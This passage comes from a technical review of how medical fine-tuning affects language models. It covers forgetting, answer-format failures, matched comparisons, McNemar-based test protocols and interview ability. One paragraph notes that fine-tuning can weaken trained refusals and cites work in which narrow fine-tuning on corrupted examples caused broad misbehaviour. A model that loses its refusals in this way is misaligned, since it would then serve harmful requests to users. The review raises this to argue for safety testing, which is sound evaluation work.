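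Many of the losses on knowledge questions were probably failures of answer format rather than losses of knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues allowed the models to output only an answer letter, the loss rate without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and the win rate rose to 16.9%. Some medical models had evidently become worse at giving an answer in the required form, much as InstructGPT had on DROP before it saw worked examples. This is still a fault in a model that people want to use, but it needs a different fix from lost knowledge.

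A few models did gain. BioMistral-7B was the only one to beat its starting model more often than it lost to it on knowledge questions, both with and without examples in the prompt. Without examples, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its starting model, Llama 2 70B, on seven of the eight clinical-note tests. Llama 2 70B had only been pretrained, so part of that gain may come from learning to answer questions at all.

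The last two rows of the table give results after both models in each pair got SFT on a test's own training questions. On knowledge tests, the medical model then never lost to the other model in the pair, and it gained 1.6 points on average. So the medical training still helped a little there, but it made almost no difference on clinical notes. Medical models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on the older Llama 2.

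These results cover only multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 and 2024. Jeong and colleagues did not test long answers, and they acknowledge that a newer medical model could do better.

### Why earlier papers found larger gains

Jeong and colleagues could reproduce the more favorable results for medical models by making their own comparison less fair. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model, used it for both models, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. On knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

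The prompt alone could reverse a result. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Clinical-Camel-70B beat Llama 2 70B on none of the knowledge tests and lost on 36.4%. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompt, Clinical-Camel won on 54.5% and lost on none. On one of these tests, the formats that worked best for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". Jeong and colleagues also checked the developers' evaluations of nine earlier sets of medical models. None tested whether the gains could be due to chance, and three did not compare the medical models with the models they started from.

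Some comparisons are also misleading because they don't pair a fine-tuned model with its own base model. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) concluded that fine-tuning on medical data improves clinical reasoning, partly because MedAlpaca-7B beat Llama 2 7B. But MedAlpaca-7B was fine-tuned from the first Llama, not Llama 2.

Medical fine-tuning also has less left to add than it once did. Jeong and colleagues point out that common pretraining collections already include biomedical articles from PubMed, the same source that most of the medical models used. Fine-tuning may therefore repeat material that the general model was already trained on. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4 reached 90.2% on MedQA with a prompting method called Medprompt and no medical fine-tuning.

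Later results are more mixed. In *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from real clinical practice, most medical models still scored lower than their general counterparts. The paper attributes part of the gap to outdated starting models and to training data from journals instead of patient records, but singles out MedGemma-27B and Baichuan-M2-32B as encouraging. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to grade answers to 63 questions about HIV. MedGemma-27B scored 3.87 out of 5 for reasoning, against 3.51 for Gemma 3 27B. Together with MedGemma's large gain on MedQA, this is decent evidence that medical training can still help a recent model.

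### Clinical tasks outside the training data

A medical model may do well on MedQA because its developers trained it on similar questions, or on the same ones. To reduce this problem, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, tested models on recent case challenges from two medical journals and on a set of hospital tasks, all of which the models had probably not seen. The medical models mostly did worse than the general ones, especially on tasks that depended less on medical knowledge.

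In the most dramatic result from Dorfner and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B got 30.0% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) cases right, against 64.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenBioLLM-8B started from plain Llama-3-8B, not the Instruct version, according to Jeong and colleagues. Dorfner and colleagues also compared BioMistral-7B with a later version of Mistral than the one it came from.

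OpenBioLLM-70B is a better case, because its developers did start from the Instruct model that Dorfner and colleagues used.

| Task | OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA cases (% correct) | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| NEJM cases (% correct) | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| Questions about a long patient record (% correct) | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Recognising that the record lacks the answer (% correct) | 62.9 | 91.7 |
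| Diagnosis codes for a discharge summary (exact match, F1) | 7.4 | 19.7 |

Medical training left the case scores unchanged but made the model much worse at detecting missing information. In the published version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), Dorfner and colleagues report that the medical models were more prone to hallucinate, or make things up. In a consultation, a model that does not detect a gap in the record is unlikely to ask the patient about it.

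Dorfner and colleagues did not choose prompts separately for each model on these tasks, so a better prompt might narrow the 29-point gap, though it would have to help a lot to close it.

### The cost on general tests

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how much models lose on standard tests after medical fine-tuning. In *Me-LLaMA*, they tested several medical models on MedQA and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects and is older and easier than MMLU Pro. The MedQA scores are from models that had also trained on MedQA's training questions.

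| Starting model | Medical model | MMLU (% correct) | MedQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | PMC-LLaMA 7B | 50.1 → 47.4 | 29.8 → 27.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | PMC-LLaMA 13B | 57.0 → 54.0 | 46.7 → 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meditron 7B | 54.0 → 52.8 | 42.8 → 47.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meditron 70B | 69.2 → 67.8 | 59.8 → 60.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Me-LLaMA 13B | 57.0 → 58.0 | 46.7 → 49.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Me-LLaMA 70B | 69.2 → 71.2 | 59.8 → 62.3 |

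The losses on MMLU are small, at most 3 points, but PMC-LLaMA also did worse on MedQA. Xie and colleagues' own Me-LLaMA improved on both tests. They attribute this to general text making up a fifth of its continued pretraining data, compared with 1% for Meditron. That may be right, but PMC-LLaMA 13B, with 5% general text, lost more than Meditron. MMLU also includes nine subjects related to medicine, so Me-LLaMA's small gain there could come entirely from those subjects.

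These models are now mainly of historical interest, and MMLU would not show whether a model had stopped following instructions. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) give much better evidence of the trade-off in *Fully Open Meditron*. They fine-tuned six general models on the same set of about 600,000 medical examples and tested each model before and after. The medical average in the table below covers four sets of multiple-choice questions and HealthBench. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

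| Starting model | Medical average | MMLU Pro | IFEval | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 47.2 → 53.8 | 43.3 → 32.8 | 64.7 → 41.0 | 54.4 → 48.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 48.3 → 53.2 | 41.7 → 45.6 | 68.6 → 68.2 | 55.3 → 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.6 → 58.6 | 65.2 → 62.2 | 76.3 → 53.4 | 59.2 → 62.5 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.7 → 51.4 | 35.0 → 38.5 | 71.7 → 61.6 | 51.2 → 54.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 31.9 → 42.7 | 27.4 → 25.6 | 59.5 → 50.7 | 50.1 → 48.3 |
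| Apertus-8B | 35.6 → 48.4 | 34.3 → 28.7 | 68.6 → 58.4 | 51.7 → 48.5 |

(The paper gives OLMo's starting medical average as 51.5, but the five scores behind it average 48.3.)

Every model gained on the medical average, and every model except OLMo lost at least 8 points on IFEval. The size of the gain does not predict the size of the loss. OLMo gained 5 medical points with almost no loss, although a model's average can stay steady even if it now gets some questions wrong that it used to get right. Gemma gained 1 medical point and lost 23 on IFEval, even though Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues adjusted its weights in smaller steps than any other model's. MedGemma-27B reached a higher medical average, 60.7, and still scored 72.5 on IFEval, so medical training does not have to cause a loss as large as Gemma's.

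The two smallest models made large gains, but more than half of each gain came from one test, PubMedQA, on which Apertus-8B rose from 37.6% to 75.6%. The answers on PubMedQA are yes, no or maybe, so 37.6% is not far above guessing. Apertus-8B may have improved more by learning the answer format than by learning medicine.

Answer format probably also explains some of the losses. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues left the questions about clinical guidelines out of the training data, Apertus-70B's score on MMLU Pro dropped from 32.8 to 12.8, close to random guessing among ten options. The model probably stopped answering in a form that the scoring program could read, since training on fewer clinical guidelines is unlikely to make it forget most of its physics and law.

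Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tried adding general instruction examples, equal to 10% of a public collection, to Apertus-70B's training. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, recovered from 41.0 to 61.9. They describe the medical gains as largely preserved, which is fair for multiple-choice questions, where the MedQA score rose by 3 points. But on HealthBench, which tests open-ended medical answers, the score fell from 40.1 to 32.6 under the judge they used for this experiment, close to the 32.3 the model scored before any medical training.

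Domain fine-tuning can probably weaken trained refusals too, even when the data contain nothing harmful. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests in the same late stages of training as it learns to follow instructions, and the IFEval results show how easily further training can disturb what it learned then. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite research by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on corrupted examples in one narrow area led to bad behaviour in many others, but those examples were deliberately bad. Their own tests reveal little about refusals, because the language model they used as a judge barely distinguished answers on harmlessness, while doctors saw clear differences. A developer should therefore test refusals before and after fine-tuning.

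### Medical products against leading general models

Doctors mostly choose between a medical product and a general chatbot, rather than between a medical model and the model it was fine-tuned from. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) compares two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The same team at NYU Langone Health had reached a similar conclusion with older models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

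The team used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 anonymised questions that doctors had asked a GPT model at the hospital during their work. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had written each answer. Dennstädt reports the study's results for the German news site heise.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
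|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude and OpenEvidence differ by three questions out of 500, too few to be meaningful. The HealthBench gaps are much larger. The clinicians' ratings are the most useful evidence, because the questions were real and the raters did not know which system wrote each answer. Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above search results, scored 3.27, about the same as the two medical products. The clinicians' safety ratings did not differ statistically significantly between systems. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

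Both companies objected. According to JMIR, OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method, and asked the journal to retract the paper. It is fair to dispute the choice of questions, because doctors may ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a medical product. A separate comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Jean Feng and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users, which could favour OpenEvidence instead.

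Even if every score is right, the *Nature Medicine* study cannot show what fine-tuning does. The companies do not publish how they trained their systems, and the researchers say they cannot determine why the products did worse. OpenEvidence could run on a smaller model, search the literature badly or have poor instructions in its prompt, and any of these would lower its scores without any forgetting. The "general" models may also have been trained on plenty of medical data. The study is useful to a hospital deciding what to buy, but it is weaker evidence about alignment tax than a single row of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' table.

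### When specialising makes sense

A hospital can keep patients' data private by running an unmodified general model on its own computers, so privacy, a common reason to want a medical model, does not require medical fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues could not test ChatGPT or GPT-4 on their hospital datasets because they were not allowed to send patients' data to an outside company. Privacy and certification can also come with a product whatever its training. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* notes that OpenEvidence complies with US health privacy law and that Prof. Valmed is a certified medical device in Europe, but the study's blinded raters preferred the answers of ChatGPT-5 Thinking to those of both.

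The argument for medical fine-tuning is stronger when a hospital has to use a small model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), MedGemma 4B beat three of the five small models from other companies on medical exam questions, although it was the smallest model tested. MedGemma 27B beat two much larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. These are not matched comparisons, but a clinic with one graphics card can use them to see what works best at a size it can run.

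Fine-tuning may also help in narrow subfields, which general training data may cover thinly. The NYU team acknowledges that results could differ for highly specialised fields or a single hospital's procedures. Blinded experts rated *GastroGPT*, a model customised for gastroenterology, at 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for general models. It did particularly well at gathering additional history, the skill that other medical models seemed to lack. However, the sample was small, and none of the general models was the one GastroGPT was built from.

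The computing time needed depends mostly on the method. Xie and colleagues ran one pass of continued pretraining on the 70-billion-weight model in about 700 hours on 160 graphics processors, or about 112,000 processor-hours. One pass of instruction tuning took 560 processor-hours. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, using newer processors, fine-tuned Apertus-70B in 213 processor-hours and Apertus-8B in 40. Many hospitals could afford that much computing time. Testing the model properly, and again each time a better starting model comes out, may well cost more than the fine-tuning.

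### Leaving the general model unchanged

Dorfner and colleagues suggest retrieval as an alternative to fine-tuning. Software searches a trusted collection, such as current clinical guidelines, and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. The model's weights stay the same, and when a guideline changes, the hospital only has to replace a document.

With retrieval, the search may still return the wrong passage, and a long prompt can itself reduce a model's performance, as it did with Askell and colleagues' small models. Retrieval also doesn't guarantee a good product. Dennstädt describes it as one of the methods on which makers of medical AI base their promises, but both products in the *Nature Medicine* study performed worse than the general models.

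A developer can also let the general model run the consultation and give it a medical model as a tool. The general model questions the patient, decides what to do next and sends the collected facts to the medical model for an opinion. This would suit medical models like HuatuoGPT-o1 and UltraMedical, which were better at diagnosing than at questioning on MAQuE. The weak point is the handover, because the general model has to call the medical model whenever it is needed and pass on every relevant fact.

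Running two models also takes more memory, which is a drawback for a clinic that wanted a small model. LoRA needs less because the clinic keeps one general model, switches on added medical weights for the diagnosis, and switches them off before the next question to the patient.

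## How can the loss be measured reliably?

The most reliable way to measure a loss is to give the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same questions or tasks and count losses and gains separately. Many published comparisons report only average scores, which can hide large changes in both directions. The starting model also needs a second run, because its answers vary somewhat even when its weights do not change.

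### What an average score hides

Kim and colleagues use the simplest measure. They test a model $\pi$ on $K$ general benchmarks, put each score $c_j(\pi)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the average. The loss is the starting model's average minus the fine-tuned model's:

$$C(\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}c_j(\pi),\qquad \text{loss}=C(\pi_{\text{start}})-C(\pi_{\text{tuned}}).$$

This is quick to compute, and a large loss is a clear warning. A loss near zero is much less informative, because a gain on one benchmark can cancel a loss on another. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further on legal data. Its scores rose by less than 1% on MMLU Pro and IFEval but fell by 16.4% on multilingual tests.

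Gains and losses also cancel within a single benchmark. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it gets 60 of those 700 wrong but 50 of the other 300 right. Its score falls only from 70% to 69%, although 110 answers changed between right and wrong. A model that lost 10 correct answers and gained none would have the same score. If the 60 lost answers concern drug interactions and the 50 new ones concern rare skin diseases, a doctor who uses the model to check prescriptions is much worse off.

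### Forgetting and backward transfer, question by question

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the two models on each question. For question $i$ out of $N$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. Forgetting ($F$) is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer ($BT$) is the share that go from wrong to right:

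$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\big],\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\big].$$

In the example above, $F$ is 6% and $BT$ is 5%, and the difference between them is the one-point loss. (Some older work uses "backward transfer" for the net effect on earlier tasks, which can be negative. Here it counts only gains.)

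On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. A model may guess right before training and guess wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. There should then be one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ gets a share $x=(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. They multiply the starting model's lucky share by the fine-tuned model's error rate and subtract the result:

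$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\big),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max\big(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0\big).$$

The chance term for backward transfer equals the one for forgetting, so $BT_{\text{true}}=\max(BT-F_{\text{chance}},0)$. The correction doesn't alter the net change unless it reduces forgetting or backward transfer to zero.

A model also cannot forget what it never knew. The ceiling on forgetting is the starting model's accuracy without its lucky guesses, and the ceiling on backward transfer is the same quantity for the fine-tuned model:

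$$F_{\max}=\max\!\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right),\qquad BT_{\max}=\max\!\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{post}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right).$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gains no new answers. Then $F$ is 0.10, and

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{0.20}{3}\times 0.30=0.02,\qquad F_{\text{true}}=0.10-0.02=0.08,\qquad F_{\max}=\frac{4\times 0.80-1}{3}\approx 0.73.$$

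The model has lost 8 points out of a possible 73, or about 11%. Harmon and colleagues use the same example but put the corrected figure at "only about 6%", both in the final paper and in the version they released in 2025. Their formula gives 8%. The mistake seems to affect only this example.

The correction is rough because it assumes that the fine-tuned model gets the lucky questions wrong at its average error rate, 30% in this example. The starting model answered those questions correctly only by chance, so the fine-tuned model will probably do worse on them than on the rest. If it guesses afresh on all of them, it will get three quarters wrong, and luck will account for 5 points of forgetting instead of 2. If it repeats the same guesses, as a model with nearly the same weights might, luck will account for none of the forgetting.

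Harmon and colleagues checked their method against a stricter count. They ran every test at least three times with different random seeds and counted a question only if two runs of the same model agreed. The two measures correlated strongly across the tests, so the correction is probably good enough for comparing many models. A developer testing only one model can do better by measuring the noise directly.

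### Forgetting at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after one stage of training. The tests were mostly multiple-choice and covered about 100 subjects. The table gives overall forgetting and backward transfer after the correction, as a share of all questions.

| Stage of training | Models after training | Forgetting (%) | Backward transfer (%) |
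|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4 to 8.0 | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of general models | Qwen2.5-Instruct, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 6.7 to 10.8 | 8.2 to 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of pretrained models | QwQ-32B, three R1 Distill models | 5.4 to 9.3 | 10.0 to 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
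| Reasoning training of instruction-tuned models, little data | s1.1, LIMO | 2.6 to 7.7 | 5.8 to 9.1 |
| The same, much data from many subjects | OpenThinker, three versions | 2.9 to 12.6 | 5.3 to 9.7 |
| The same, much data from mathematics or code only | OpenMath2, Nemotron Code Reasoning | 14.9 to 28.8 | 4.2 to 6.7 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting below 10% low, from 10% to 20% moderate, and above 20% high. Most of the losses are low, and the researchers conclude that ordinary training pipelines cause much less forgetting than research on continual learning had suggested. Only the models trained narrowly on mathematics or code had higher losses.

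It helps to count forgetting and gains separately, because they can offset each other in an average score. The 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder forgot 7.6% and gained 6.2%, so its average would have changed little. Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less, but this is hard to see in the totals for the four sizes (6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%) because the larger models had more to forget. As a share of the ceiling, forgetting falls steadily with size, from 13% for the 3B model to 9% for the 32B model.

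Qwen2.5-Math lost the most in subjects far from its training, with 20.0% forgetting in the liberal arts and 17.8% on questions about culture. It also lost more correct answers than it gained in mathematics, even though it was trained on mathematics. Part of the measured loss may come from the test conditions, since this model could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, compared with 32,768 for most of the others. Its successor, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, often did not follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages, so its measured forgetting of 21.4% is not all lost knowledge.

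The rows for continued pretraining are the cleanest comparisons, because both models in each pair received prompts with worked examples. In the rows that start from a pretrained model and end with a chat or reasoning model, only the earlier model received examples. On MMLU, only the later model reasoned step by step. These differences in prompting probably caused some of the backward transfer in those rows.

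### Turnover in medical answers

Agha and Anwar (2026) did a similar count for medical fine-tuning in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*. They used LoRA to make five medical versions of the general model Qwen3.6-27B, then tested these and the original on the same 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam set with ten options per question. Turnover is the share of questions that a fine-tuned version got right and the original got wrong, or the reverse.

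| Model | Training data | Correct (%) | Answers lost | Answers gained | Turnover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 43.8 | – | – | – |
| A | Short reasoning, some sources repeated up to eight times | 26.9 | 566 | 153 | 29.3 |
| B | Mostly long reasoning written by the starting model, plus clinical cases | 41.7 | 216 | 165 | 15.6 |
| C | As B, in equal parts | 41.3 | 218 | 159 | 15.4 |
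| D | As B, with a larger LoRA scaling factor | 42.2 | 242 | 204 | 18.2 |
| E | Short reasoning written by experts | 41.7 | 211 | 160 | 15.1 |

Versions B to E scored within 2.5 points of the starting model, yet each changed the result on at least 15% of the questions. The same happened on 500 questions from each of two easier exam sets. On one of them, MedMCQA, version B scored 2.2 points higher than the starting model but got 30 questions wrong that the starting model had got right.

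It is unclear how much of this turnover fine-tuning caused, because Agha and Anwar ran every model once, always taking the most probable next token, and so could not measure how stable the starting model's own answers were. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, exactly one of two independent runs will be correct with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is one half when $p$ is one half. A model with even odds on 30% of a test and perfectly stable answers on the rest would therefore show 15% turnover between two runs without any fine-tuning. A model that gets only 44% of a hard test right could well have that many uncertain questions. After a median of about 3,100 tokens of reasoning, even a small change in the weights might change whether such an answer is correct.

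Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing lowers version B's forgetting from 8.8% to 5.2% and its backward transfer from 6.7% to 3.1%. The turnover figures are good evidence that average scores miss many changes, but they are much weaker evidence that a version with 15% turnover has lost 15% of any knowledge or ability.

Version A, by contrast, lost almost four correct answers for each one it gained, a ratio far too lopsided to be due to chance. Yet on 500 MedQA questions it scored only 2.4 points below the starting model, the same as version B. Testing on MedQA alone would have missed the largest loss in the study.

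### Measuring conversations and plans

Exam questions are convenient because each has a single correct answer. For interaction and planning tasks, a developer needs several measures.

Thede and colleagues assembled the broadest set of matched tests so far, with about 14,500 items from 30 benchmarks. The tests separately measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions, including in tool calls and conversations over several turns. They fine-tuned seven general models on an equal mix of general material and legal or medical data, then compared each with its original version.

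After supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, the Llama models' tool-calling scores fell by 7.2%, mainly because of failures in multi-turn conversations. Scores for consistency across turns fell by 16.6% for the Llama models and 10.2% for the Gemma models, but changed little for the Qwen models. These matched comparisons are evidence that domain fine-tuning can make models worse at interaction, though none of the tests is a medical consultation.

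These percentages are relative, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. Severity labels are therefore not directly comparable between studies. Thede and colleagues use "moderate" for a relative fall of 5% to 10%, while Harmon and colleagues use it for forgetting on 10% to 20% of all questions.

For a simulated consultation or a customer-service task, a developer could record the following.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
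|---|---|---|
| Task success | Cases that end with the right diagnosis, or with the right order changed | Better medical knowledge can make up for worse questions |
| Validity of tool calls | Calls that the software can read, that name the right tool, and that contain the right details | A model that makes one easy call can score 100% |
| Role adherence | Replies in which the model stays in its role and follows its instructions | If a language model does the rating, it may reward a polished style |
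| Information gathered | Relevant facts that the patient revealed | A model can collect a fact and then ignore it |
| Steps taken | Turns, tests and tool calls, including repeated and misordered ones | A short conversation can be efficient, or can stop too soon |

MAQuE already measures role adherence and information gathered. The three parts of a valid tool call should have separate scores, because they fail for different reasons. A missing bracket makes a call unreadable, but a readable call can still look up the wrong patient.

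It is best to compare the number of steps only on cases that both models solved, because a model that names a diagnosis after two questions looks efficient even if it is usually wrong. To measure planning, the developer can also set rules in advance for the order of steps, such as taking blood cultures before giving antibiotics, and have a program check the record of each case against them.

Conversations are noisier than exam questions, because the simulated patient can reveal different facts in each run. Both models should face the same patient model with the same settings, and each case should run several times. The analysis should treat the whole case as one observation, because a bad question early in a conversation affects every later turn.

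### Is it a format failure or a loss of ability?

A low score may only mean that the scoring program could not parse the replies, as with some of the medical models above. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put the correct answer inside a Python program, and that others gave a number when the test required an option letter. When they tested the Qwen2.5-Coder models with a chat prompt and no worked examples, forgetting looked severe, but much of it disappeared when the prompt included worked examples.

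The first check is to score the same replies again with a more flexible method. Harmon and colleagues replaced a pattern-matching program with a second language model. This made Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct's losses look less extreme but did not change the overall trends. The second model was shown the correct answer, which may have made its scores too high.

Agha and Anwar used a better safeguard on version A, which put its answer in the expected form in only 12% of its replies. One clinician read a random sample of 50 of the other replies and a second read 25 of those 50, both without seeing the correct answers or the program's readings. Their readings matched the program's every time, so version A's low score was very probably not a scoring error. Version A had mostly stopped using the expected form, and it was also giving more wrong answers.

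Length limits can cause similar errors. Version D reached the limit of 8,192 tokens in 18% of its replies, compared with 5% for the starting model, and it lost far more answers when it did. When Agha and Anwar left out the questions on which either model had reached the limit, version D's turnover fell from 18.2% to 14.5%, about the same as version E's. Rerunning those questions with a higher limit would be better, since leaving them out probably removes the harder questions.

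The second check is to change the task slightly and test both models again. The developer can add worked examples, or allow only the valid option letters as output, as Jeong and colleagues did with medical models. For tool calls, a program can repair missing brackets and misspelled field names and then run the call. If the repaired call works, the model chose the right action but formatted it incorrectly. If the repaired call still specifies the wrong test or the wrong patient, the problem is more serious.

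Both scores belong in the results, because a formatting error may take only a new prompt or a small program to fix, while a loss of ability may need more training.

### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these methods. It uses the earlier example of 60 lost and 50 gained answers out of 1,000.

1. **Use the exact starting model.** The test questions should have played no part in training or in choosing between versions. Agha and Anwar designed some of their later versions after seeing MedXpertQA results, which makes their significance tests less convincing.

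2. **Set the loss limit first.** This is the largest loss the developer would accept for each ability, for example 2 points on general knowledge. After seeing the results, it is too easy to decide that a 4-point loss is minor.

3. **Keep the conditions the same.** Both models need the same prompts, sampling settings, length limits, tools and simulated patients. The prompt should not favour either model, since Jeong and colleagues could reverse a result by using one that suited the medical model. A second test with the best prompt for each model can show how much the prompt matters.

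4. **Run the starting model twice.** The two runs need different random seeds and the sampling settings that users will have, because at temperature zero they would be almost identical. Suppose the second run loses 45 of the first run's correct answers and gains 45 others. Forgetting from noise alone is then 4.5%, so only about 1.5 points of the fine-tuned model's 6% need another explanation. Unlike the correction for guessing, this also works for written answers and conversations.

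5. **Use a paired significance test.** McNemar's exact test looks only at the answers that changed. If fine-tuning had no net effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, where $b>c$, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p=2\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

For 60 losses and 50 gains, $p$ is about 0.39, so a difference this large could easily be chance. When each case has several runs, the developer can average them and then resample whole cases to get a confidence interval. Developers who test many abilities should also correct for the number of tests, since about one in twenty will otherwise appear significant by chance.

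6. **Compare the whole interval with the limit.** A result that is not significant does not prove that there was no loss. The approximate 95% interval for the net loss is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

   which here runs from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 3.1. With a limit of 2 points, the model has neither passed nor failed. If the same rates held in a larger test, it would take about 4,200 questions to bring the upper end of the interval down to 2 points.

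7. **Read the lost answers.** The developer should sort them into unreadable replies, replies cut off by the length limit, and wrong answers, and then repeat the test with a changed format. For conversations, this means reading whole transcripts, because garbled or repetitive replies may not affect any of the scores.

8. **Train again before judging the method.** One fine-tuned model is enough to decide whether that model is fit for use. To find out whether a training method causes a loss, the developer needs several models trained in the same way with different random seeds, because a single bad result could come from an unlucky run.

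## Is the weakness forgetting, or too little practice?

The weakness probably comes from both, but too little practice seems to explain more of it. General models also do worse in conversation than on written cases, and medical fine-tuning cannot be the cause because they never had any. However, some medical models interview patients worse than the general models they probably came from, and too little practice cannot explain that difference.

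### What each explanation predicts

In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) had several models interview simulated patients. The two that did worst, OpenBioLLM-70B and UltraMedical-70B, were both medically fine-tuned. The researchers suggested that these models had seen too little medical conversation during fine-tuning, which led to catastrophic forgetting or an alignment tax. This combines two explanations, too little practice and forgetting, that are better kept apart.

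Under the forgetting hypothesis, the starting model could interview patients but lost some of that ability because of medical training. Under the insufficient-exposure hypothesis, the starting model never had enough practice to interview well, and training on medical questions and answers did not provide that practice. If the second hypothesis is right, the medical model is about as weak at interviewing as its starting model was.

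Both can be true of the same model. Let $S_0$ be the starting model's score on an interaction task, $S_{\text{med}}$ its score after medical training, and $S_{\text{prac}}$ the score it would have reached with plenty of practice instead. Then

$$S_{\text{prac}}-S_{\text{med}}=\underbrace{(S_{\text{prac}}-S_0)}_{\text{missing practice}}+\underbrace{(S_0-S_{\text{med}})}_{\text{loss}}.$$

The loss term includes abilities that training has only suppressed. The hypotheses disagree about which term is large, and they make different predictions.

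| What to test | Forgetting | Too little practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Interviews well | Interviews about as badly as the medical model |
| Checkpoints saved during medical training | Interview score falls | Interview score stays low and flat |
| Medical training with a little interactive data mixed in | Score stays near the starting model's | Score rises above the starting model's |
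| The same interactive data given to the starting model | Little gain | A clear gain |

The last row is easy to overlook. A medical model that improves quickly with a little interactive data could be recovering an old skill, as one mathematics model did with 100 examples, or learning a new one. Training on Fang and colleagues' 1,235 consultations nearly doubled the share of essential topics that Qwen3-4B, a general model with no medical fine-tuning to recover from, asked about.

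### General models are also worse in conversation

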